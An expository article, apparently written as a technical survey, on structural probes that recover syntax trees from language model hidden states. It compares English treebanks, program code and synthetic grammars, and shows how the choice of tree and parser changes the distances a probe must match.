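# Structural probes on code and formal languages: recovering syntax trees from model representations

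## What a structural probe measures

A structural probe is a small trained map that recovers a sentence's syntax tree from the vectors a language model computes for its words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method and tested it on two English models, ELMo and BERT. Although both models were trained on plain text without syntax trees, a single matrix for each model turned its vectors into points whose distances roughly matched distances in human-annotated trees. Researchers have since applied the method to models of source code and of artificial languages whose grammar is known exactly.

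### Tokens, layers and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large, that depends only on the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base, 24 in BERT-large), and each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens in the sentence. BERT uses the tokens on both sides, while GPT models use only those to the left. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

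Researchers cannot read the information in a model's representations directly from the numbers, but a probe is one way to find out what it is. In the basic method, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train a classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's representations. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the model frozen. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the property is decodable from the hidden states. This does not show that the model uses the property, because the model could carry information that plays no part in its output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the peak of such work between 2016 and 2019 and warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence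 of information in a network.

### Grammars and the trees they assign

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, where each rule applies to its symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Four lines are enough for a small language of arithmetic:

```
E → E + E
E → E * E
E → ( E )
E → a | b | c
```

Rewriting E until only tokens remain produces a string of the language. The string's parse tree records which rule produced each part. This grammar is ambiguous because it assigns two parse trees to `a + b * c`, one that groups `a + b` and one that groups `b * c`. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the string equals 9 under the first tree and 7 under the second. Designers of programming languages remove the ambiguity with further rules (here, that `*` binds more tightly than `+`), so that a parser returns one tree for each program. English has no such rules, so an annotator has to choose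 a tree for a sentence like "I saw the man with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope.

Compilers work with two kinds of tree. In the concrete syntax tree every token of the text is a leaf, while the abstract syntax tree, or AST, keeps the constructs and drops much of the punctuation. For `(a + b) * c` they look like this:

```
concrete syntax tree          abstract syntax tree

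E                             *
├─ E                          ├─ +
│  ├─ (                       │  ├─ a
│  ├─ E                       │  └─ b
│  │  ├─ E ─ a                └─ c
│  │  ├─ +
│  │  └─ E ─ b
│  └─ )
├─ *
└─ E ─ c
```

The concrete syntax tree has thirteen nodes, and the abstract syntax tree (AST) has five. The AST omits the parentheses, but its structure preserves their grouping.

The structural probe started from a third kind, the dependency tree, which has no nodes except the words themselves. Each word hangs from the word it depends on, its head, and one word is the root. Hewitt's companion blog post to the paper, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food":

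```
was
├─ chef
│  ├─ The
│  └─ went
│     ├─ who
│     └─ to
│        └─ store
│           └─ the
└─ out
   └─ of
      └─ food
```

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge from "was", although "was" comes six words later. "Store" is right next to "was" but four edges away. Tree distance, unlike word order, reflects that it was the chef who was out of food.

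### The map and its loss

Write d(i, j) for the tree distance between words i and j, and hᵢ for the hidden state of word i at some chosen layer. (Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average their vectors.) The probe is a matrix B, with as many columns as a hidden state has numbers and k rows, where the researcher picks k. It sends each hidden state hᵢ to a point Bhᵢ in a space of k dimensions. The predicted tree distance is the squared length of the straight line between two such points:

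```
predicted distance(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
```

Training looks for the B that makes the predictions match the annotated trees, by minimising

```
loss(B) = Σ over sentences s   1/|s|²  ·  Σ over pairs (i, j)   | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |
```

The inner sum adds up the error over all pairs of words in a sentence. A sentence of |s| words has |s|² pairs, so the loss divides the sum by |s|² to keep long sentences from dominating. The vertical bars around each error take its absolute value. The blog post omits these bars, but without them the loss would keep falling as the predicted distances grew without limit.

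This test is demanding because B can only rotate the space, stretch it and discard directions. The same B also has to serve every sentence in the corpus, and within a sentence it has to get the distance right between words at opposite ends as well as between a word and its head. Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep neural network in place of B would almost certainly parse better. But they wanted to test the strict hypothesis that tree distance is a global geometric property of the hidden states, and a more powerful probe would have made that hypothesis harder to test.

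Distances don't determine which of two linked words is the head. A second probe does this with a separate matrix B, trained so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates the depth of word i, which is the number of edges between it and the root. The head is the shallower of the two linked words.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but left open why it did. Within months, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. The smallest tree that illustrates their explanation is a star with a centre R and three leaves, such as a verb with three dependents. Each leaf is at tree distance 1 from R and 2 from the other leaves.

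If R is at the origin and the leaves are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance from R to any leaf is 1. The squared distance between any two leaves is 1² + 1² = 2, by Pythagoras. These squared distances exactly match the distances in the tree.

Ordinary, unsquared distance cannot match the same numbers. Leaves 1 and 2 must be 2 apart, and each must be 1 from R. The path through R is then as long as the straight line between the leaves, so R must be their midpoint, and leaf 2 must be directly opposite leaf 1. The same argument puts leaf 3 directly opposite leaf 1. Leaves 2 and 3 therefore occupy the same point, but the tree requires them to be 2 apart. This is true in any number of dimensions.

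Squared distances can represent any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. If the root is at the origin and each other node is one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to every other edge, then a path of m edges consists of m perpendicular unit steps, and the squared distance between its ends is m. This arrangement uses n − 1 dimensions for a tree with n nodes, so a B with 64 rows can represent any tree of up to 65 words. Coenen and colleagues add that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore approximate the arrangement by giving each word a random offset from its head, without coordinating the offsets across the sentence.

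Real hidden states only approximate this ideal. After the probe's transformation, the average squared length of an edge in BERT, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Squared distance also violates the triangle inequality, which a true distance must satisfy. This doesn't affect the recovered tree, because the tree depends only on the order of the distances, and taking square roots after training gives a true distance without changing that order.

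### Reading out a tree and scoring it

Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words without loops and with the smallest total distance. Perfect predictions must yield the annotated tree, because linked words are at distance 1 and all other pairs are at 2 or more. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues point out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) that the distances only need to be in the right order, so errors can change the tree only if they change this order. For example, if the probe predicts that "was" is closer to "store" than to "chef", the spanning tree can attach "was" to the wrong noun.

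The edges of the resulting tree have no direction. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) uses the depth probe to add directions. Its algorithm allows links only from shallower to deeper words, scores each link by its predicted distance, and searches for the best directed tree.

Hewitt and Manning report two scores for the distance probe. The first, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of edges in the annotated tree that also appear in the spanning tree, ignoring punctuation. The second is the Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances, which compares only their rank order and equals 1 when the orders agree completely. They compute the correlation for each word, average it over sentences of equal length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Unlike UUAS,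 which depends on getting the immediate neighbours right, the correlation also covers pairs of words that are far apart in the tree.

Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences. These are the results on its test set:

| Source of the distances | Correct edges (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 | 0.58 |
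| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, through one untrained layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

A baseline that links each word to its neighbour, with no model at all, finds almost half the edges because so many English dependencies join adjacent words. Probing a recurrent layer with random weights, which mixes information between words but has learned nothing, raises the figure to almost 60%. Only about 23 of BERT-large's 82 points can therefore be credited to training. That is still a large gap, and the depth probe shows a similar one. It identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time from layer 16 of BERT-large, against 64.4% from the untrained layer. The probe also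 needed relatively few dimensions to recover syntax. Raising k beyond 64 or 128 did not improve accuracy, though the hidden states had up to 1,024 dimensions.

Results from later models are broadly consistent with these older numbers. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran the same probe on five models, up to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-2 peaked at a UUAS of 77.6 on the treebank's development set. They were mainly interested in how accuracy differs between syntactic relations. The probe recovers passive auxiliaries ("was *sold*") very well and adverbial clauses very badly, although the two are about equally common in the corpus. Three quantities account for 74% of the variation between relations: the typical distance between the two words in the sentence, how much that distance varies, and how diverse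 the head words are.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness when linked words are far apart, using sentences built to isolate the effect of distance. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points with a gap of only three words, although such sentences are easy for people to parse. On ordinary text, the probes still did far better than raw distances between hidden states, except on the most deeply nested links, where they had no advantage.

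### Model, probe or annotation

BERT's UUAS of 82.5 depends on the hidden states, on the probe and its loss, and on the trees that count as correct. Researchers have changed the score by varying each of these while holding the others fixed, so it does not measure only how much syntax BERT has learned.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix B and the hidden states of a multilingual BERT, but replaced the structural probe's loss with one from an older kind of parser. This loss is the total predicted length of the annotated tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the two trees coincide. The change raised UUAS by 11.1 points in English and improved it in seven of the nine languages tested, but the original probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. The parser's loss only requires linked words to be near each other and other pairs to be far apart, while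 the structural probe has to get the whole ranking of distances right. The two probes used the same hidden states and had the same number of parameters, yet they gave different measures of how much syntax this BERT encodes.

Kulmizev and colleagues compared probe scores on two annotation schemes for the same sentences in 13 languages. The schemes treat function words differently. In "chased the cat from the room", the first links "chased" directly to "room", while the second goes through "from". Multilingual BERT scored about 3 points higher on the first scheme at its seventh layer, and more than 10 points higher in Italian and Japanese. Conventional parsers learned both schemes about equally well (89.9 against 89.6), so the gap does not simply mean that one set of trees is harder. It may reflect a real property of BERT. It also means that the amount of syntax a researcher reports depends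 on which scheme their treebank uses.

The words in a sentence also affect how well probes recover its tree. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal English and tested them on sentences in which many words were replaced by pseudowords of the same grammatical category, leaving the trees unchanged. With the parser-style loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With the structural probe, GPT-2's correlation dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability in context hardly affects the probe, which seems slightly at odds with these results. The findings may be compatible, since an unexpected real word still has a meaning that the model encountered in training.

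Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude from the drop that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on ordinary text can learn to rely on meaning (chefs run out of food more often than stores do) and then fail on sentences without such cues, whatever the model has encoded. They argue that telling a probe's reliance on meaning apart from a model's lack of syntax would require training the probe on sentences without these cues, and they propose using artificial treebanks.

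*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared the probe scores of 32 models with their performance on a benchmark of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, where a good model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Probe scores did not predict which models would do well on the benchmark as a whole. The only grammatical phenomenon with a significant correlation was the agreement of words like "himself", and a control probe trained on word meanings could produce a similar effect there. So a model's behaviour cannot validate its probe score either. The trees treated as correct came from an automatic parser, which adds another possible source of error.

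Hewitt and Manning suggested in 2019 that their probe might find other kinds of graph. Program code and formal languages are obvious candidates because their trees don't depend on an annotator's judgement. A compiler's grammar determines a program's tree, and the generator that produces a string in an artificial language can record its tree at the same time. Researchers still have to choose which kind of tree to use, such as a concrete or an abstract one. If a probe scores badly, the tree may be missing from the model, or the probe may have failed to find it.

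## Choosing the language: treebank, program code or synthetic grammar

A low score on a treebank may mean that the model lacks the tree or that the probe failed to find it. It may also mean that the annotated tree is wrong, or is only one of several defensible trees. Program code and synthetic grammars avoid most of this annotation problem, because a parser or a generator supplies the tree. But much of the structure of code is visible on the surface, so a probe can score well even if the model represents little of that structure. Researchers can avoid such surface cues by writing a synthetic grammar and training a model only on text it generates, but nobody uses such a model in practice.

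### How reliable treebank trees are

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured how often trained people agree on English dependency trees. Their five annotators were students with two months of training and several months of annotation experience. For each of 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank, two annotators drew a tree from scratch, and two others each corrected one of the trees. The two trees had the same head for 93.07% of words before correction and 94.17% after. When the grammatical relation also had to match, agreement was 88.32% before correction and 90.33% after.

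Hewitt and Manning's best probe missed 17.5% of the edges in the same treebank, so disagreement on about 6% of heads could explain only part of its errors. This disagreement matters more when two models differ by a point or two, since one may fit the annotators' habits better. Agreement also depends on the annotators' expertise. *A UD Treebank for Bohairic Coptic* (2025) reports 95.15% agreement on heads between experienced researchers, compared with initial scores in the 80s for student novices annotating another Coptic dialect.

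Many treebanks began as parser output that people then corrected. Berzak and colleagues tested how this affects the trees, using 360 sentences by learners of English. The Turbo parser found 87.29% of heads when scored against trees that people had drawn and other people had corrected. It found 91.86% when scored against trees that people had made by correcting Turbo's own output, because the reviewers had left many of its choices unchanged. Where the two sets of trees disagreed about a head, a judge who did not know their origin preferred the human-drawn version 64% of the time. A probe trained on corrected parser output therefore learns some of the parser's mistakes.

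Other disagreements come from the sentences themselves. Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, use the example "Put the block in the box on the table". Either the block goes into a box that is on the table, or a block that is in the box goes onto the table. Adding "in the kitchen" raises the number of trees to five, and a fourth phrase raises it to 14. With n such phrases the count is a Catalan number:

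```
trees(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

trees(3) = 20 − 15          = 5
trees(9) = 48,620 − 43,758  = 4,862
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Church and Patil's parser returned 4,862 trees for a sentence with nine prepositional phrases.

People reject most of these trees without noticing them, because the meanings are absurd. But where two readings both make sense, the annotator's choice changes the distances a probe must match. In a scheme that links nouns directly, "box" and "table" are one edge apart in the first reading of Church and Patil's sentence and three edges apart in the second, through "block" and "put". If the model's hidden states fit the first reading and the annotator chose the second, the probe scores lower even though the first reading is also valid.

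Even experts who see the full sentence sometimes disagree with the treebank. Collins and Brooks, in *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*, cite a test in which three treebanking experts decided whether a phrase belonged to the verb or the noun, as in "joined the board as a nonexecutive director". The experts matched the Penn Treebank 93.2% of the time when they saw the full sentence and 88.2% when they saw only the four main words. *THIVLVC* (2026) examines where a Latin parser departs from reference trees and finds annotation errors, differing conventions and cases that the guidelines cannot settle, such as whether *hic* is a determiner ("this") or an adverb ("here"). If a treebank stores only one tree per sentence, the other reading counts as an error.

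### What the annotation scheme decides

Kulmizev and colleagues compared Universal Dependencies (UD) with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which routes links through function words. They traced most of the difference in probe scores to tree height, the longest path from the root to a leaf. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.91 edges against 4.20 for UD. Across the 13 languages, the extra height of the SUD trees correlated at 0.82 with the probe's advantage on UD. In Japanese, where the probe scored much higher on UD, SUD nearly doubles the height, from 4.40 to 8.18. In Turkish, where the probe had no such advantage on UD, SUD adds only about a third of an edge. So part of a probe score reflects the shape of the trees, regardless of what the model has learned.

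For this reason, *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) argues that studies of syntax in language models should state which syntactic representation they assume. The problem extends beyond the structural probe. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that the choice of formalism changed the results of probing multilingual BERT for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom.

Treebanks that share an annotation scheme can still assign different trees to the same text. In *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, Zeldes and Schneider (2023) compared the two largest English UD treebanks, EWT and GUM. A parser trained and tested on EWT found 93.2% of heads, but one trained on GUM and tested on EWT found only 88.2%. Differences in genre and annotation conventions both contributed to the drop. For example, the head of "Hong Kong" is "Kong" in EWT and "Hong" in GUM, so the edge connecting the name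 to the rest of the sentence ends at a different word. Annotations also change over time. GUM treated "data-driven" as one token until a 2021 release split it into three to match EWT, and the two treebanks have become more consistent with successive releases.

*How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (2026) reports that the distance between linked words differs across treebanks of the same language by more than sampling error, though it could not separate the effects of annotation and genre. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probe accuracy depends heavily on this distance, so the choice of treebank can change a probe's score even when the model and the annotation scheme stay the same.

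A scheme may also leave out structure that a model does encode. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained ordinary structural probes on EWT and applied them to questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In UD, the second subject and its verb ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one edge apart in all three sentences. Yet in most layers of each of the 13 models, the probe put "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat", and put "him" and "eat" further apart when "to" came between them. The differences were roughly 5–20% of the usual distance. The intervening "to" might explain the longer distance, since Diego-Simón and colleagues showed that structural probes tend to link words that stand close together. But word proximity can't explain why "he"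 and "ate" were closer than "him" and "eat", because both pairs are adjacent.

Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units of clause structure in Chomsky's Minimalist Program. To test this, they swapped the internal representation of the main verb between sentence types. In eight of the 13 models, two pairs of words then moved in opposite directions, as their account predicts. This only moderately supports their explanation. Whatever the cause, a probe scored against UD distances would count these differences as errors.

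### What a parser settles

A parser returns one tree per program, and the same tree each time it is run, so a tester can collect as many trees as storage allows. The tester must still choose which kind of tree to use, and this choice changes the distance matrix for a given expression.

"One tree per program" does not mean one tree per line. Elder, in *building broken c parsers*, gives the example of `a * b;` in C. If `a` is a variable, the line is a multiplication. If an earlier line has made `a` the name of a type, the same characters declare `b` as a pointer to a value of that type:

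```
a is a variable               a is a type

expression statement          declaration
└─ *                          ├─ a
   ├─ a                       └─ * (pointer)
   └─ b                          └─ b
```

In these simplified trees, `a` and `b` are two edges apart on the left and three on the right. *Jim Roskind on C ambiguity* gives a more complicated case, `T(*b)[4];`. This line declares `b` as a pointer to an array of four values if `T` is a type, but if `T` is a function, it calls `T` and then looks up an element of the result.

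C compilers commonly deal with this by having the parser record which names are types. The component that splits the text into tokens then checks that record before passing on the next token. This is easy to get wrong. In *A simple, possibly correct LR parser for C11*, Jourdan and Pottier (2017) say their parser avoids several mistakes found in other implementations, and they supply a set of tricky programs for testing.

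Elder also shows that removing one line can make a later line ungrammatical:

```
typedef int a;

int main(void) {
    int a;
    a++;
    return 0;
}
```

The first line makes `a` a type, and `int a;` makes it a variable again inside the function, so `a++;` can increment it. Without `int a;`, the line `a++;` is a syntax error. Cutting functions out of C files can therefore remove declarations that the syntax tree depends on. If the model sees only the same fragment, its hidden states cannot reliably indicate which syntax tree is correct.

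Python raises a different problem, because indentation marks where its blocks end:

```
if ready:              if ready:
    load()                 load()
    start()            start()
```

The two snippets have identical visible symbols, but `start()` runs only if `ready` is true in the left one and always runs in the right one. A tester who strips whitespace from Python before giving it to a model therefore removes part of the syntax.

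Code with a syntax error has no correct tree. In `(a + b * c`, the missing bracket might belong after `b` or after `c`, and the two repairs group the expression differently. Some parsers, such as tree-sitter, still return a tree by skipping tokens or inserting missing ones, but that tree is a guess, much like an annotator's. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only complete programs that parse without errors.

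### Surface cues, repetition and names

Even when a probe recovers the correct tree from code, it may be relying on surface cues. In `f(a, g(b, c))`, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets gives the nesting depth at each point. A probe could recover much of the tree from a model that tracks only this count. Keywords such as `if` and `return` also mark the construct that follows. English has similar cues in words like "that" and "of", but code makes its cues mandatory.

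*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of text. It investigates why code is so much easier to predict than English, and whether grammar is the whole reason. Keywords, operators and punctuation made up 61.5% of the tokens in the Java corpus, while function words and punctuation made up 46.9% of those in the English corpus. In Haskell, the share was lower than in English.

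To separate the effect of grammar from the effect of programmers' habits, they gave language models the syntax trees along with the text. The English trees came from the Penn Treebank and the Java trees from a parser. They first had to make the two comparable:

- The Java trees were abstract and the English ones concrete. They added a node to the Java trees for every missing bracket, semicolon and keyword, so that both kinds of tree contained the full text in its original order.
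- The English node labels were more detailed. They shortened labels such as ADVP-TMP, an adverbial phrase of time, to ADVP. This left 93 labels for English and 81 for Java.
- Java trees were available in any quantity. They took a random sample of files to match the size of the English treebank.

One remaining difference was that Java trees have longer paths from root to leaf than English trees, because a Java tree covers a whole file and an English tree covers a single sentence. If Kulmizev and colleagues' result about tree height carries over to code, this alone would make Java trees harder for a probe to recover.

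Casalnuovo and colleagues then wrote each tree out as a sequence, with every node before its children, and trained models to predict the next item. They scored only the tokens of the original text, using entropy, which is zero bits for a token the model predicts with certainty and one bit for a token it gives a probability of one half. The table shows how much lower the typical entropy was in Java than in English. An n-gram model predicts from the last few items, a cache adds a memory of recent text, and an LSTM is a neural network that can use longer contexts.

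| Model | Java's advantage, text only (bits) | Java's advantage, with trees (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| n-gram with cache | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Small LSTM | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Larger LSTM | 3.4 | 0.9 |

With the larger LSTM, the trees removed about three quarters of the gap, so they must have helped with English more than with Java. One would expect this if the preceding Java text already reveals much of the structure. However, some of the effect may come from the trees' labels, which indicate what kind of token comes next, rather than from the grouping.

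Given the tree, the larger LSTM predicted 23.4% of Java tokens with certainty, against about 4.9% of English ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, most often opening parentheses and dots in Java and commas in English. The small LSTM reached only 9.9% in Java, so the figure depends on the model as well as the grammar. But brackets and dots also show where a construct begins or continues, so a probe can use them as cues to the syntax tree.

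Grammar does not explain all of the repetition. When Casalnuovo and colleagues deleted the keywords, operators and punctuation from Java and the function words and punctuation from English, the gap in predictability between the two grew from about 4.3 to 6.6 bits. The size of this gap is somewhat uncertain, because the LSTM used to measure it replaced all but the 75,000 most frequent words with a single "unknown" token, which is easy to predict. Counts of repeated phrases, which need no such limit, supported the same conclusion. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that programmers stick to familiar forms because code takes effort to read and write. With the LSTM, US legal code and cooking recipes were only about 1.1 bits harder to predict than Java, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

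Much of the repetition in code is local. A memory of the last 5,000 tokens improved prediction by about 1.2 bits in Java and not at all in English. If a probe's training and test examples come from the same project, nearly the same line may appear in both. Putting each project entirely in either the training set or the test set reduces this risk, but it does not help with idioms such as `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)`, which appear in almost every project.

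Names are another cue, much as word meanings are in English. A probe could learn that `i` tends to appear inside square brackets, or that `file` is usually a function argument. Code allows a cleaner test of this than English does, because a program still runs after every variable is consistently renamed, and the parser can confirm that its tree has the same shape. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used pseudowords for the same purpose in English. In both tests, a drop in score could come from the probe or from the model.

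### Writing the grammar

With a synthetic grammar, researchers can remove these cues before training the model. They can choose words at random so that no word predicts its place in the tree, or design a language without brackets. They also know every string the model has seen. If they leave all strings nested more than five levels deep out of the training data, they can test the probe on those strings, knowing that the model cannot have memorised them. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on public code.

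The generator also supplies the exact probability of each possible next token, which nobody knows for English or Java. Before probing a model, researchers can compare its predictions with these probabilities to check that it has learned the language. If it has and the probe still fails, the likely explanation is that the probe missed the tree or that the model predicts well without using the tree. If the grammar is ambiguous, the recorded tree is again only one of several possible trees.

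Diego-Simón and colleagues used synthetic sentences only for testing. They generated 80,000 English test sentences from small grammars, but the models had learned from ordinary text and the probes from EWT. Generating the sentences let them vary one property at a time. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox protects", are adjacent however many clauses surround them. Accuracy on this link still fell as the nesting grew deeper, so the distance between the words cannot be the reason. However, the researchers could not control what the models and probes had learned from natural text.

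Full control over a synthetic grammar requires training a new model, usually a small one, on artificial text. Its hidden states have little to encode apart from the grammar, while a deployed model's must also encode meaning, facts and style. A probe might therefore find trees more easily in the small model. The small model might also rely on a shortcut that works only because the language is simple. A result on a synthetic grammar is strong evidence about the method and that model, but applying it to a deployed model requires a further argument.

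The table below takes the treebank as its starting point and lists which sources of error the other two choices remove, keep or add.

| Source of error | Treebank | Program code | Synthetic grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' mistakes and disagreements | Present | Removes | Removes |
| Several readings of one string | Present | Removes for complete programs; keeps for fragments | Removes if the grammar is unambiguous |
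| Choice between kinds of tree | Present | Keeps | Keeps |
| Differences between corpora | Present: genre and conventions | Keeps: projects and coding styles | Removes |
| Visible marks of structure | Some: commas and function words | Adds brackets, keywords and indentation | Depends on the design |
| Repetition | Some | Adds | Depends on the design |
| Meanings and names as cues | Present | Keeps, but renaming can test for them | Removes |
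| Training text outside the tester's control | Present | Keeps | Removes |
| Distance from deployed models | None | None for models of code | Adds |

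## Choosing the tree and computing its distances

Two parsers for the same language may return different trees for the same program. According to *Writing the Grammar*, a guide to the widely used parser generator Tree-sitter, infinitely many context-free grammars describe any given programming language. These grammars accept the same programs but can put different numbers of nodes between the same tokens, so the distances a structural probe has to match depend on the grammar. The distances can differ even for an expression as short as `a + b * c`.

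### One expression, three sets of distances

All three trees below group `b * c` before adding `a`, so they give the expression the same value. The flat tree has one node for each operation, and its leaves are the tokens. Its distance matrix is on the right:

```
flat tree                    a   +   b   *   c

sum                      a   0   2   3   3   3
├─ a                     +   2   0   3   3   3
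├─ +                     b   3   3   0   2   2
└─ product               *   3   3   2   0   2
   ├─ b                  c   3   3   2   2   0
   ├─ *
   └─ c
```

The path from `a` to `b` goes up to the sum, down to the product and down to `b`, which makes three edges. `b` and `c` share a parent, so they are two edges apart.

Compiler textbooks often build precedence into the grammar, with separate levels for sums, products and single items:

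```
expression → expression + term  |  term
term       → term * factor      |  factor
factor     → ( expression )     |  a  |  b  |  c
```

A product can contain a sum only inside parentheses, so this grammar is unambiguous. The price is a chain of nodes above each variable:

```
textbook tree                    a   +   b   *   c

expression                   a   0   5   8   6   7
├─ expression                +   5   0   5   3   4
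│  └─ term                   b   8   5   0   4   5
│     └─ factor              *   6   3   4   0   3
│        └─ a                c   7   4   5   3   0
├─ +
└─ term
   ├─ term
   │  └─ factor
   │     └─ b
   ├─ *
   └─ factor
      └─ c
```

Now `a` and `b` are eight edges apart, four up and four down, and `b` and `c` are five apart. In the operator tree, the operators themselves are the inner nodes:

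```
operator tree                a   +   b   *   c

+                        a   0   1   3   2   3
├─ a                     +   1   0   2   1   2
└─ *                     b   3   2   0   1   2
   ├─ b                  *   2   1   1   0   1
   └─ c                  c   3   2   2   1   0
```

The textbook tree also changes the order of the distances, which matters more than their larger size because a probe can stretch the space. In the flat tree `+` is closer to `a` (2) than to `c` (3), while in the textbook tree it is closer to `c` (4) than to `a` (5). Over the ten pairs of tokens, the Spearman correlation between the flat and textbook distances is only 0.36, so a probe that reproduced the flat tree perfectly would score 0.36 against the textbook tree. The flat and operator trees correlate at 0.61. The textbook and operator trees correlate at 0.82 because the textbook tree's chains place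 the variables farther out and leave the operators near the centre, as in the operator tree.

Real parsers differ just as visibly. In *Evaluating the Impact of Source Code Parsers on ML4SE Models*, Utkin, Spirin and colleagues (2022) ran eight parsers on the same Java methods. Tree depth here is the number of nodes on the longest path down from the root.

| Parser | Main use | Median nodes | Median depth |
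|---|---|---|---|
| JavaParser | Transforming Java code | 28 | 6 |
| JDT | Java support in the Eclipse editor | 31 | 6 |
| JavaLang | Parsing Java from Python | 36 | 7 |
| srcML | Converting code to XML | 42 | 8 |
| ANTLR | Generating parsers from grammars | 56 | 8 |
| Tree-sitter | Fast parsing in text editors | 60 | 8 |
| PSI | Language support in IntelliJ editors | 93 | 9 |
| Spoon | Analysing and rewriting Java | 109 | 8 |

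The differences also affected models that take syntax trees as input. Utkin and colleagues trained two such models to predict a method's name. Changing the parser raised the simpler model's F1 score from 24.3 to 30.9, and the two models did best with different parsers. The study did not test probes, but Kulmizev and colleagues found that taller dependency trees lowered probe scores. Two studies of the same code model could therefore disagree because one used JDT and the other PSI.

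### Why a spanning tree cannot recover an AST

A minimum spanning tree can recover a dependency tree because every node in a dependency tree is a word. In the flat and textbook trees, the tokens are leaves, and the inner nodes are constructs with no hidden state of their own. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) points out that the smallest possible distance between two code tokens is 2, because two leaves always have at least one inner node between them.

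A minimum spanning tree on the flat tree's distance matrix has to join `a` to `+`, connect `b`, `*` and `c` with two of the three links between them, and join the two groups with one of six links of length 3. This gives 3 × 6 = 18 minimum spanning trees. None of them is the syntax tree, which has seven nodes and six edges, because a spanning tree over five tokens has four edges. UUAS is also meaningless here because the correct tree has no edges between tokens.

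*On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (Hayamizu and Fukumizu, 2015) proves the general rule that if a tree whose nodes are exactly the given points reproduces their distances, it is the unique minimum spanning tree. The operator tree satisfies this condition, so its minimum spanning tree is the operator tree itself. The flat tree doesn't satisfy it, because its tokens `b`, `*` and `c` are all 2 apart and no tree on three points can make all three distances equal. Reproducing these distances requires a fourth point in the middle, which is the product node.

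This difference is easy to miss when carrying the method over from English. In *What Do They Capture*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) applied the structural probe to code models and justified it by saying that two nodes are neighbours if their distance is 1. In their example, however, the tokens `for` and `in` share a parent and are 2 apart. The mistake does not affect their experiment, because they compared predicted and true distances directly and did not build a spanning tree.

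The operator tree avoids the problem for arithmetic, but many constructs have no operator. The call in `f(x)` has no token of its own except the parentheses, and two successive Python statements may have only a line break between them. To build a tree of tokens, a tester would have to choose a head for every such construct, much as the designers of dependency schemes do for English.

### What distances between leaves determine

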